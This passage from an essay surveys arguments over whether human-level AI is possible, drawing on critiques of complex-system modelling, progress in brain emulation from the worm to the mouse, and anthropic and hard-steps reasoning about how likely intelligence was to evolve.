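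Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large enough group grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949). If everyone starts with $100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $13,000, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Fewer than one player in seven finishes ahead, and the high average comes from a few who win enormous amounts.

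Landgrebe and Smith argue that non-ergodicity matters to machine learning because training only makes a network's average error small on a sample of past cases. The usual statistical guarantee that the network will also do well on new cases assumes that they come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. A network trained to forecast air travel on records from 2019 had no such guarantee for 2020. They think that new cases in human life never come from the same distribution as past ones, so nobody can collect an adequate sample.

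The gamble is easy to model, however. Anyone who knows the rule can calculate both the average result and the typical one, and a network trained on the records of many players could learn the range of outcomes a new player faces. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the example does not generalise to real complex systems. Non-ergodicity alone therefore doesn't make a process impossible to model mathematically, and their argument depends on the further claim that living systems follow no stable rule that anyone could find. Learning can also succeed without a guarantee that past experience will apply. A child who moves to another country has no such guarantee and usually learns how things work anyway.

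Landgrebe and Smith raise the same doubt about the approximation theorem, which assumes a stable function on a fixed, bounded domain. Counting a person's past experience as part of the input answers much of this objection. Weather never exactly repeats itself either, yet it follows the same laws of motion every day. But this reply doesn't identify the function for a person.

### Replies to the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

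If the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle is true, a universal computer can simulate a brain. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is only a conjecture, as Deutsch himself said. They also argue that modern physics doesn't support it, because physical models are very incomplete and mostly fit artificial or highly idealised situations.

They also point out that the principle only covers what a computer could simulate once someone had supplied the equations and the starting state. A brain contains roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. Nobody has a model of all that or could measure its starting state. This is their best reply, because a program can exist without anyone being able to write it. But the reply assumes that a simulation must track every particle. Heat jostles the particles in a living brain all the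 time, and cells replace most of their proteins within days or weeks, yet people keep their skills for decades. Whatever stores a skill must survive these changes, so a model can leave out a great deal, though nobody knows exactly what it has to keep.

Finally, they say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events and would not predict an open environment. But brains don't predict an open environment either, and a simulated brain would only have to respond to it as well as the original does.

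### The double pendulum

A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, is far simpler than a brain, yet no computer can predict for long how a particular one will swing. Suppose errors grow tenfold every second. If someone measures the starting angles to within a thousandth of a degree, the prediction may be a degree out after three seconds. Measuring them a thousand times more precisely gains only another three seconds. Some people conclude that if computers can't simulate two rods, the existence of brains is no reason to think computers can simulate one.

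But computers can simulate the typical behavior of a double pendulum. A simulated pendulum tumbles in the same irregular way as a real one and flips over about as often. Its motion soon differs in detail from the original's, but so would that of a second real pendulum released from as close to the same position as possible. Simon makes this point about hurricanes. Models can produce storms with the general profile of hurricanes even if they cannot predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land. A human-level learner only has to be of the right general type, as every healthy newborn is, although someone who hopes to live on as a computer program may want an accurate copy of one particular brain.

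Simon also thinks it debatable how chaotic healthy brains are. He concedes that nobody has yet shown that typical human behaviour can be reproduced in this way. A simulated pendulum behaves like a pendulum because its equations are right. A brain model with the wrong equations could behave in a fundamentally different way from a brain, not just differ in detail. If its neurons excited one another slightly too much, for example, activity might spread through it like an epileptic seizure. Chaos therefore doesn't rule out a good enough brain model, but somebody still has to find the right equations and parameter values.

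### Coping without a model

Landgrebe and Smith's definition of intelligence creates a difficulty for their argument. They define it as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". They also hold that brains are physical and that nobody can model such processes mathematically. So some physical systems cope with a changing world although no adequate mathematical model of it exists. Anyone who thinks a machine could not do the same needs to identify a physical property that brains have and machines could not, and that explains this ability.

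Simon argues that people deal imperfectly with hurricanes and stock market crashes, and that computer models, though flawed, may be the best tools they have. On this argument, either coping requires an adequate model of the storm or the market, in which case people don't cope, or it requires less, in which case a machine may manage with less too. Landgrebe and Smith have answered that the argument Simon attacks is flawed but was never theirs. They maintain that the brain is not a computer, and that people's ability to cope is therefore no evidence that a computer could. Their reply is consistent, but it makes their case depend almost entirely on showing that a machine would have to emulate a brain and that no machine can.

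### Rapaport's review

Smith's colleague William Rapaport, a computer scientist, doubts both claims. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (Rapaport, 2024) first notes that "We cannot model complex systems" might mean that nobody knows how to yet, or that nobody ever could. Turing's proof about whether programs halt established the second, stronger kind of impossibility. Rapaport finds no such proof in the book, which mostly surveys existing methods and argues that they fall short. The book allows that mathematicians will discover new types of model, but it says that leaders in the field have ruled out a big enough revolution, and cites the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Rapaport suspects that physicists before Newton and Leibniz could have made the same argument against the mathematics that made modern physics possible.

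Rapaport also asks how good a model needs to be. The book says that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have it, and Rapaport thinks a car would be safe enough if it had fewer serious accidents than they do. Partial models may even be better than complete ones. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of hot air would be distracted, and people act on a very incomplete picture of the world.

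Landgrebe and Smith deny that they demanded perfection. They say that nobody can model, at any level of exactness, even a foraging parrot that masters a new situation at the first attempt, because mathematics can describe only regularities and such behaviour is irregular. This answers the charge of perfectionism, but neither this reply nor their later paper provides the proof that Rapaport asked for. In the later paper, they call artificial general intelligence mathematically impossible, but they also say that they don't regard a complex system's dynamics as uncomputable once known, and that models of such systems can't be obtained in practice.

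Rapaport's most damaging objection is that a machine only has to perform somewhere within the range of human abilities, by whatever means, so it doesn't need to copy a brain. He compares the book's argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough, even though a rocket could get there.

Landgrebe and Smith think engineers can't build something to a specification without a model that predicts its behaviour. But engineers who train neural networks choose a design and a training procedure without equations that predict the finished network's answers. Landgrebe and Smith regard the trained network itself as the model, and they expect it to fail on material unlike its training data. This is a prediction, not a mathematical result, and they concede that the faults they find in AI benchmarks don't confirm it.

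Simon adds that computers already run processes with many of the seven properties. While a network trains, its weights keep changing, it often enters a region it never leaves, and tiny differences can lead to different results. The Game of Life also produces complex behaviour from a few rules. Landgrebe and Smith reply that such programs only mimic some aspects of what complex systems do. But mimicking the right aspects would be enough for human-level learning.

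### New uses for an engine block

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, argue mainly from improvisation. Their central concept is the affordance, an opportunity or obstacle that the surroundings present to a creature with goals. Someone with a leaking ceiling might wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and hold it there with tape. They think general intelligence requires this ability and that no algorithm has it:

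1. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. An engine block can drive a car, form the chassis of a tractor, hold down papers, store wine bottles in its cylinders or crack coconuts.
2. One use does not follow logically from another. Knowing that the block makes a good paperweight does not reveal that it can crack coconuts.
3. An algorithm can only work out the consequences of the categories and properties that its program already contains.
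4. An algorithm therefore cannot discover a truly new use for anything.

They compare an algorithm's world to a box of Lego. The bricks can be combined endlessly, but only through fixed kinds of joints. A person with sticky tape and a knife can use the bricks in ways that no list of permitted joints includes.

The argument is weak because it assumes that a program's categories have to describe what objects can be used for. A program that simulates solid objects might represent only their shapes, their masses and the force at which they break. If it drops the block on a coconut, the coconut cracks, even though nobody programmed in this use. Roli and colleagues allow that an algorithm could find the use if it already had the relevant properties and a rule about breaking things. They would presumably object that the simulated physics is also a fixed set of categories. But a faithful emulation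 of a brain would also be an algorithm with fixed categories, such as neurons and synapses, and it would improvise as well as the original. To deny this, they would have to say that something in the brain is not computable. They do cite Penrose to support the idea that mathematical insight is not algorithmic, so their argument has the same problems as his.

Roli and colleagues also argue that organisms have goals because they have to keep themselves alive and repaired, whereas nothing matters to an algorithm. Jaeger develops this contrast in *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023). According to Roli and colleagues, an AI system's inputs completely determine its outputs, while an organism's actions also depend on its internal organisation, which has a history. A contributor to the forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* replies that a network's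 learned weights are such an internal history. This seems right about memory, but leaves open whether an AI system has goals of its own. A system could still learn well without its own goals if somebody else chose what it should learn.

### The worm

Neuroscientists have been trying for decades to build working models of small brains, and their results are direct evidence about what people can model. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes a simulation, which matches what a brain does by any means, from an emulation, which matches it by reproducing the internal causes. A language model trained on a person's diary might write in their style, but if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, its answer would probably be made up. An emulation of the person's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

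The oldest test case is the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. John White and three colleagues published its wiring in 1986, including about 5,000 chemical synapses. Almost forty years later, Zanichelli and colleagues reported models that reproduce specific behaviours of the worm, but not the whole animal.

The worm's wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how that effect changes with the worm's condition. In 2023, Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and two colleagues used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time while recording the others, to measure how signals spread between more than 23,000 pairs of neurons. The results differed from predictions based on anatomy, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on distant cells without a synapse between them.

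Recordings of normal activity aren't enough to identify the right model either, because very different models can produce the same activity. A neuron may fire at a moderate rate because it receives weak excitation, or because it receives strong excitation and almost equally strong inhibition. An observer can't tell which from the firing rate, but a drug that blocks inhibition will hardly affect the neuron in the first case and will make it fire much faster in the second. In 2004, Astrid Prinz and two colleagues simulated about 20 million versions of a small circuit that controls a crustacean's stomach and found that very different settings produced almost identical rhythms. Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics*, conclude that collecting more data of the same kind will not remove this ambiguity.

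Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar have a more encouraging result. They took artificial networks whose properties they knew and tried to predict the networks' activity from the wiring alone. This often failed, but when they added recordings from a small subset of the neurons, they could predict the activity of the rest. Real neurons are more complicated than the ones they used, so it is not yet known whether this works in an animal.

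### The fruit fly

In 2024, the FlyWire project published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, and his colleagues used an earlier version of the map to build a model of the whole brain. Every neuron in the model follows the same simple electrical rules. Incoming signals raise or lower its voltage, the voltage leaks away, and the neuron fires if the voltage passes a threshold. The strength of each connection depends on its number of synapses, and each neuron's predicted neurotransmitter determines whether it excites or inhibits its targets.

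When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that helps a fly extend its mouthparts to feed. The model also predicted which other neurons would set off this motor neuron, and the team confirmed many of these predictions by using light to activate those neurons in living flies. The model also had some success with a grooming circuit.

Shiu's model predicted the results of new experiments even though it omitted almost everything about a neuron except its connections. This is evidence that a model of a living brain can predict some things without being nearly complete. However, feeding and grooming reflexes involve fairly short paths from the senses to the muscles. Unlike a living fly's neurons, the model's neurons stay silent until someone stimulates them, and its synapses never change, so it can't learn. Kording and colleagues, who include Shiu,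 say that FlyWire lacks molecular data and so leaves out key influences on when neurons fire and how they combine their inputs.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues estimated the unknown properties of a circuit by assuming what the circuit is for. They modelled 64 types of cell in the fly's visual system, kept the measured wiring fixed, and trained the unknown properties until the network could detect motion. The network's activity then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, which they had not used in training. Kording and colleagues object that the method depends on guessing the task correctly, and that a different task might require different values for those properties.

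Early in 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fly body connected to Shiu's brain model. The Verge responded with an article called *No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer*. That verdict is well founded, because the map behind the model covers the brain but not the nerve cord, which coordinates a fly's legs. Some other program has to turn the brain's commands into steps, and that program may be largely responsible when the simulated fly walks convincingly. A better test would be whether the combined system predicts what a real fly does after researchers silence a particular neuron.

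### The mouse

In 2025, the MICrONS project published its study of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, about one five-hundredth of the brain. The researchers recorded about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, then sliced and imaged the same tissue. Their reconstruction contains more than 200,000 cells and about half a billion synapses. Kording and colleagues call the project one of several efforts to match brain structure with activity, but say most such datasets lack molecular detail, direct measurements of electrical currents, or enough experimental interventions to test a model.

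The project also produced a network that predicts how neurons in the visual cortex respond to a video. Eric Wang and colleagues trained it on recordings from several mice. With a little extra data, it worked on new mice, and it also predicted responses to kinds of images missing from its training. In Zanichelli's terms, this is a simulation, because the researchers didn't build it from the wiring. It still counts against a sweeping version of Landgrebe and Smith's claim, because it modelled part of a complex system well enough to keep working when the data distribution changed. However, predicting the responses of cells in the visual cortex for a few seconds falls far short of predicting what a mouse will learn.

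Mapping a mammal's whole brain is very expensive. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate for all 70 million neurons of a mouse. Imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, and paying people to check the traced connections would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, or $100 to $300 per neuron. At $100 each, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion.

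Recording neural activity is harder still. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet captured individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. They expect that researchers will be able to map far larger brains than they can fully record, and so will have to infer how most cells behave from the brain's structure. They also estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. With so few people and so little suitable data, slow progress so far is only weak evidence that the task is impossible.

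### A single neuron

Nobody knows how much of a neuron's internal detail a brain model needs. David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London investigated this in 2021 by training artificial networks to imitate one large neuron from the cortex. A network needed five to eight layers to predict the neuron's spikes to the millisecond. One type of receptor in the neuron's synapses accounted for much of this complexity, since a single hidden layer was enough when they removed it.

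The networks imitated a detailed computer model of a neuron, so the result is only as realistic as that model. They also had millions of weights, many more than necessary. Aaron Spieler and colleagues later designed a different kind of artificial neuron that matched the same model with fewer than ten thousand.

The difference matters for Carlsmith's estimate of the computation a brain needs. A network with 5 million weights that updates every millisecond performs about 10<sup>10</sup> FLOP/s. One such network for each of 10<sup>11</sup> neurons would perform 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s in total, which Carlsmith thought less than 10% likely to be necessary. With ten thousand weights per neuron, the total is about 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, which is twenty times the top of his main range but well within the combined rated speed of 100,000 B200 chips. Both totals are probably too high, because most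 of the brain's neurons are small cells in the cerebellum that receive only a few inputs each.

### Predictions that would test the claim

Kording and colleagues propose to obtain the missing information by training a program to translate images of brain tissue, showing molecules as well as wiring, into the electrical properties that a simulation needs. The training examples would come from tissue that researchers had both recorded and imaged, but large datasets of this kind don't exist yet. Researchers could use the trained program on brains too large to record.

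They would judge the program by its predictions about interventions that its training didn't include, and would fix the tests before anyone saw the results:

| Level | What the model has to predict | What the experimenters change |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | The size and timing of the response to an incoming signal | Drugs and the release of transmitter |
| Cell | How its firing rate depends on the current it receives | Drugs that alter its ion channels |
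| Circuit | How the activity of a whole population changes | Light that controls chosen neurons, or new sensory input |

The retina is their first choice because its input is light, its output is a set of spike trains, and biologists know its cell types well. They accept that the programme fails if it can't succeed even there. Modelling the worm would show whether molecular data improve on predictions from wiring alone. Two worms don't respond identically to the same stimulus, so a fair score would count a model as good enough if it predicts a worm about as well as another worm does.

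None of these tests requires the model to learn, the ability that matters most here. Flies would suit such a test because they learn within minutes to avoid an odour paired with an electric shock. Researchers could build a model from the brains of untrained flies, give it the same odours and shocks as living flies, and see whether it learns and forgets as fast as they do and confuses the same odours.

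If a fly model passed, Landgrebe and Smith would have to give up the claim that no organism's behaviour can be modelled well enough to reproduce it, because by their definition a fly is a complex system too. They could still say that people are different. A failure would be harder to interpret, since the researchers might have left out a molecule that matters. But if predictions stopped improving while measurements kept getting better, Landgrebe and Smith's explanation would become much more plausible.

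## Whether evolution's success was luck

Evolution produced brains without a model of a brain, so the argument from evolution could succeed even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can obtain such a model. But the argument still assumes that evolution's success was not a fluke. To test that assumption, Shulman and Bostrom compare a universe where intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one where it evolves on only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. If the universe is large enough, some civilisations exist in either case, and each finds that evolution produced it.

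This is an observation selection effect, a bias in evidence that arises because any world we observe must contain observers. Shulman illustrates it with sonar, which bats and dolphins use. People could have evolved on a planet where no animal had sonar, so finding it on Earth is evidence that it isn't extremely hard to evolve. Finding intelligence here isn't the same kind of evidence, because people couldn't have evolved on a planet without it.

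### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about how to reason in such cases. Shulman and Bostrom explain the two main rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room and knows how the experiment works. Suppose you are one of them and find that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

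According to the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself in. Before you see the number, heads and tails are equally likely. A random person is certain to be in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but has only a 1% chance (10 in 1,000) if it landed tails. The probability of heads is therefore 1/(1 + 0.01), or 100/101.

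The Self-Indication Assumption adds that your existence is evidence for hypotheses on which many observers exist. Tails creates 100 times as many people as heads, so tails is 100 times as likely before you see your room number. A low room number is 100 times as likely under heads, so seeing one makes heads and tails equally likely again.

| Rule | Probability of heads before seeing the number | Probability of heads after seeing a number from 1 to 10 |
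|---|---|---|
| Self-Sampling Assumption | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| Self-Indication Assumption | 1/101 | 1/2 |

Shulman gives two reasons someone might accept the Self-Indication Assumption. The first is an analogy with a radio show that flips a coin and calls one random number from the phone directory if it lands heads, or 100 if it lands tails. Anyone who gets a call should strongly suspect tails, and perhaps existing is like getting a call. The second is that if everyone in the rooms bets on tails at even odds before seeing their number, a thousand people win when the coin lands tails and only ten lose when it lands heads.

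An opponent can reply that the people in the directory exist whether or not their phone rings, but there is no similar list of possible people waiting to exist. The Self-Sampling Assumption also has a problem, because its answer depends on the choice of reference class. If the class includes only people who have already found themselves in the first ten rooms, the room number is no evidence and the probability of heads stays at 1/2.

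### A verdict that looks too cheap

If we treat our civilisation as a random sample of all evolved civilisations, as the Self-Sampling Assumption allows, our existence doesn't show whether intelligence evolves easily, because every such civilisation comes from a planet where it evolved. We can still learn how easily a trait evolves if civilisations don't need it. For example, if sonar evolves on either 1% or 100% of planets with civilisations, finding it on Earth multiplies the odds of the higher figure against the lower one by 100.

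Under the Self-Indication Assumption, our existence makes easy evolution almost certain. Someone who starts out undecided between Shulman and Bostrom's two possibilities should conclude that easy evolution is about 10<sup>1000</sup> times as likely, because it would produce that many times more observers like us. Even if biologists had evidence that favoured the hard possibility by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be 10<sup>976</sup> to 1 in favour of the easy one.

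The calculation is a little less one-sided when it includes more of what we observe. Humans appeared late in Earth's habitable period and see no aliens. Few civilisations would be in that position if intelligence arose quickly everywhere, so the rule allows for the evolution of intelligence being moderately difficult. It also makes it more likely that something stops civilisations from spreading after they arise. Katja Grace has argued that this counts against powerful AI, which should be good at overcoming obstacles to space travel. Shulman and Bostrom think her point may not matter, because the same rule makes it very likely that we live in a computer simulation, and advanced AI would make large simulations easier to produce.

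Critics object that this settles a question about biology with almost no biological evidence. The rule also has the odd consequence that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that it exists. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, add that it would be hard to reject a theory on which every planet has an enormous number of copies on "other planes". Some philosophers accept these consequences, and for them the argument from evolution is secure, but everyone else needs evidence from Earth's history.

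### Carter's hard steps

In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that people had appeared late in Earth's habitable period. Evolution took more than 4 billion years to produce them, and the brightening Sun will probably make Earth uninhabitable for complex life in about another billion. He saw no reason why the time evolution typically needs to produce intelligence should be close to the time a planet stays habitable. If it were much shorter, people should have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it is much longer, so most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence evolves. On the few where it does evolve, it must do so while the planet is still habitable, however slow evolution usually is, and it often does so late.

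Carter supposed that evolution has to complete a series of hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than the whole habitable period. The economist Robin Hanson explored the consequences of this model in *Must Early Life Be Easy?* (Hanson, 1998). He imagined someone trying to open five locks, one after another, by guessing at random. The locks have from one to five dials of ten digits each, and on average they take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to open. The person has only one hour, and we hear only about people who open all five. A successful person's times might look like this:

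| Average time to open the lock (hours) | Time in one successful attempt (hours) |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.00491 |
| 0.1 | 0.0865 |
| 1 | 0.249 |
| 10 | 0.281 |
| 100 | 0.321 |

The two easiest locks take roughly their usual time. The other three take about as long as one another, although their average times differ by up to a factor of a hundred. A lock with an average time of a million years would also take about that long.

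The reason is that a very hard lock, if it opens within the hour, is about equally likely to open in any minute. Several hard locks therefore open at effectively random points in the hour, and *n* random points divide the hour into *n* + 1 gaps of equal average length, counting the time left over at the end.

The time left on Earth is therefore a clue to the number of hard steps. If life has about 1.1 billion years left out of 5.5 billion, one fifth of the total remains, which is what four hard steps would leave on average. Other numbers are possible. The chance of completing *n* hard steps by time *t* is proportional to *t*<sup>*n*</sup>, so a fraction 0.8<sup>*n*</sup> of successful planets would finish as early as Earth, in the first four fifths of their time. That fraction is 21% for seven hard steps, about 1% for twenty, and two in ten billion for a hundred.

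So a selection effect could hide a few extremely lucky steps, but not hundreds of them spread over Earth's history. However, the bound doesn't limit how hard each step was, and a single step could have had odds of one in 10<sup>1000</sup>.

The timing of the hard steps matters for AI because engineers can skip any that came before nervous systems. If seven hard steps led to people and the last has only just happened, the other six fell at random times over roughly 4.4 billion years. The chance that any of them fell in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is less than 1%. There could be one hard step between apes and people, but two are very unlikely. Shulman infers that human-level AI might come soon after AI with the abilities of a chimpanzee or even a mouse.

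This inference depends on completed steps being permanent. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, modelled catastrophes that can undo them. If catastrophes harm complex life more than simple life, hard steps tend to cluster closer to the present, and biologists may have overlooked some in the past 500 million years.

Timing also can't show whether evolution avoided certain dead ends by luck. Suppose some kind of nervous system evolves quickly on every planet with animals, but only one kind in a billion can develop into anything like a human brain. If the first kind to appear takes over the available niches, most planets never evolve such a brain. The few planets where the right kind appeared first would have the same timeline as if brains were easy to evolve. This possibility is more worrying for AI than a difficult origin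 of life, because it concerns the part of evolution's work that engineers have to match.

### How much the dates can show

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the dates of evolutionary transitions to estimate how difficult the transitions were. Their fullest calculation covers four transitions: the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence. They started by assuming that the average waiting time for each transition was equally likely to fall in any order of magnitude between roughly the time a bacterium takes to divide and 10 billion billion years. They then updated on the dates, correcting for the fact that observers exist only where all four transitions happened in time.

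| Chance that a planet like Earth completes all four transitions | Weight before considering the dates | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1% | 18% | 0.03% |
| Between 1% and one in 10<sup>12</sup> | 21% | 1.4% |
| Between one in 10<sup>12</sup> and one in 10<sup>24</sup> | 32% | 9.6% |
| Less than one in 10<sup>24</sup> | 29% | 89% |

The observable universe has about 10<sup>24</sup> stars, so on this calculation we are probably alone in it. The dates are strong evidence against short average waits, since a transition that usually takes a million years would hardly ever take a billion. They aren't similar evidence against long waits, because on planets where evolution succeeds, the dates would look the same whether the average wait was a trillion years or a million times longer.

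The result depends heavily on the starting assumptions, though, which put 82% of the weight on a chance below 1% before the fossil evidence was considered. It would be much weaker if very long waits were ruled out. With three transitions, limiting each average wait to about 40 billion years would put 10% of the weight on a chance above 10%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such a limit unreasonable, because a transition that needs one exact combination of *N* genetic changes might take around 2<sup>*N*</sup> tries. That is a good reason to allow for very long waits, but it doesn't show that any of the four transitions needed an exact combination, with no benefit from partial success.

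Even if intelligent life is as rare as estimated, human-level AI may not be hard to build. The estimate covers everything since the origin of life, and nearly all the luck could have been needed for steps that engineers can skip.

### Oxygen and missing evidence

Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, think geology easily explains why people's arrival would have been greatly delayed, though Carter had written that it was hard to think of a reason. People need an atmosphere with at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen, judging by the highest places where they live permanently. Earth reliably reached that level only about 400 million years ago. Complex cells and animals also could not appear until oxygen rose, though they needed much less of it.

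If the period in which people could live began 400 million years ago and will last about another billion years, people appeared less than a third of the way through it, which is not late enough to need hard steps as an explanation.

Mills and colleagues also question whether an innovation must have been improbable because it evolved only once. The first species to make an innovation may take over the niche and prevent others from repeating it. *Homo sapiens* may have done this to the Neanderthals, although biologists dispute whether our species drove them extinct. Traces of other origins can also disappear. Biologists long thought that only one line of complex cells had turned captured bacteria into permanent organs for photosynthesis, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar about 100 million years ago. If its three known photosynthetic species had lived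 and died out a billion years ago, biologists would not know about this second origin.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had also considered oxygen. When they assumed that the last two transitions were impossible until conditions were right, short waits became more plausible, but over 60% of the weight still fell on a chance below one in 10<sup>12</sup>. This figure, too, depends on how much weight they initially gave to very long waits. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted the hard-steps model. Their alternative requires the rise in oxygen to have been likely. If it wasn't, evolution's success still depended on luck, but in geology instead of biology. That wouldn't be an obstacle for engineers, since computers don't need oxygen.

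The dates can't show whether intelligence was a fluke. They are compatible with several hard steps or none, and at most make a very large number implausible.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

In convergent evolution, separate lineages independently evolve a similar trait. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times, and the biologist Ernst Mayr took this to show that such eyes are not at all improbable. An observer could exist even if no clever animals had evolved outside its own ancestry, so under the Self-Sampling Assumption, such animals are good evidence about how easily intelligence evolves.

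The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories, visual communication and tool use. The crow lineage split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

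It would be a strange coincidence if all these lineages had needed extraordinary luck to get from a worm's nervous system to their present abilities. Shulman draws three possible conclusions:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily once animals have nervous systems.
- One very hard step separates the abilities of crows and octopuses from those of people.
- The wormlike ancestor had, by extraordinary luck, a kind of nervous system that evolution could readily extend.

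We can't easily judge how hard it is to evolve human intelligence from intelligence like a crow's, because only one living species has done it. The absence of others might suggest that it is hard, but the first species to develop technology may prevent others from following, and people have caused many extinctions. Clever animals may also use methods that don't scale up. Shulman and Bostrom compare this to chess programs, which beat every human player but whose methods don't easily carry over to other tasks. Octopuses and crows look more versatile than a chess program, so the comparison only weakens the evidence from clever animals.

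It is harder to rule out that intelligent animals owe their brains to a lucky common ancestor. The eyes of people, octopuses and flies have very different structures, but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which their common ancestor already had. The brains of intelligent animals might likewise depend on some obscure inherited mechanism. These animals also all have neurons, and evolution could have solved some problem in the design of neurons only by a fluke. This seems unlikely to stop engineers, because models of single neurons have made many successful predictions, but the models could still lack something important.

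Birds and mammals may have evolved some similar brain circuits separately. *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes* (Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues, 2025) compared chicks, geckos and mice. In all three, the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain that includes the mammalian cortex, contains sensory circuits with equivalent structures and functions. The researchers traced when and where each circuit's neurons form in the embryo and which genes they use. They found that the neurons of equivalent circuits form at different times and places, though one would expect these to match if the animals had simply inherited the circuits from a common ancestor. Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compares the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but develop in very different ways (Stockholm University, *Birds and mammals build advanced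 brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms*, 2025).

Achucarro, the neuroscience institute that led the research, reports that most excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, evolved differently in each species. But some bird cells use genes in much the same way as cells in the mammalian claustrum and hippocampus, perhaps because birds and mammals inherited these cells from a common ancestor (Labroots, 2025).

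These findings make it less likely that birds and mammals owe their abilities to a single complete circuit plan that evolved by luck long ago. They are weaker evidence about general intelligence, because the circuits process sensory information and the study used chicks rather than more intelligent birds such as crows. Birds and mammals also had a common ancestor with a pallium, and the study can't show how much luck was involved in that ancestor's evolution. Octopuses are better evidence about the role of luck because they split from our lineage before any animal had a pallium.

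Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under the Self-Sampling Assumption, the evidence moderately supports the view that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve. That seems about right for the evolution of crow-level intelligence from simple nervous systems. Convergent evolution offers no direct support for extending this view to human intelligence, and the answer there depends mostly on how likely a hard step seemed before considering the evidence.

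### What luck does to the compute estimates

Estimates of how much computation evolution used, such as Cotra's 10<sup>41</sup> FLOP, are for a single successful history. If only one planet in a million gets from the first nervous systems to human intelligence, a programmer who repeats evolution should expect to need about a million attempts, or 10<sup>47</sup> FLOP. If the odds are one in 10<sup>1000</sup>, no computer or shortcut would make the method work. Luck before the first nervous systems doesn't matter, because the simulation would start after they evolved.

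A programmer simulating evolution could also save the simulation after one unlikely step succeeded and retry only the next, which evolution on a planet cannot do. Suppose two steps each succeed once in a million attempts. Getting both would take about a trillion complete replays, but only about two million partial runs with saving. The programmer would have to recognise the right intermediate stage when it appeared, which might be hard if its advantages showed only much later.

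### Evidence that could settle it

Astronomers could test much of the dispute about life's history. If Mills and colleagues are right, many Earth-like planets should have atmospheres like Earth's at various stages of its history, with oxygen-rich ones common among older planets. If photosynthesis or the rise in oxygen was a hard step, oxygen-rich atmospheres should be rare. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make a prediction about red dwarfs, small stars that can last a trillion years. Life on planets around them would have so much longer to complete the hard steps that most observers should live there, unless such planets are far less hospitable. Since we orbit a different kind of star, they predict that something makes red dwarf planets at least 10,000 times less suitable. Finding a second, unrelated origin of life would show that life's origin was not astronomically unlikely.

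Little of this evidence would help an AI engineer, because it mainly concerns evolutionary steps that came before brains. Comparisons of octopus, bird and mammal brains would be more useful if they could show whether all three depend on the same ancient mechanism. Shulman and Bostrom also suggest that computer scientists study which artificial environments favour the evolution of intelligence, and how easily ordinary programming can reproduce evolved abilities. Once engineers have reproduced an ability, it is no longer an obstacle to building AI, even if it evolved only by luck.

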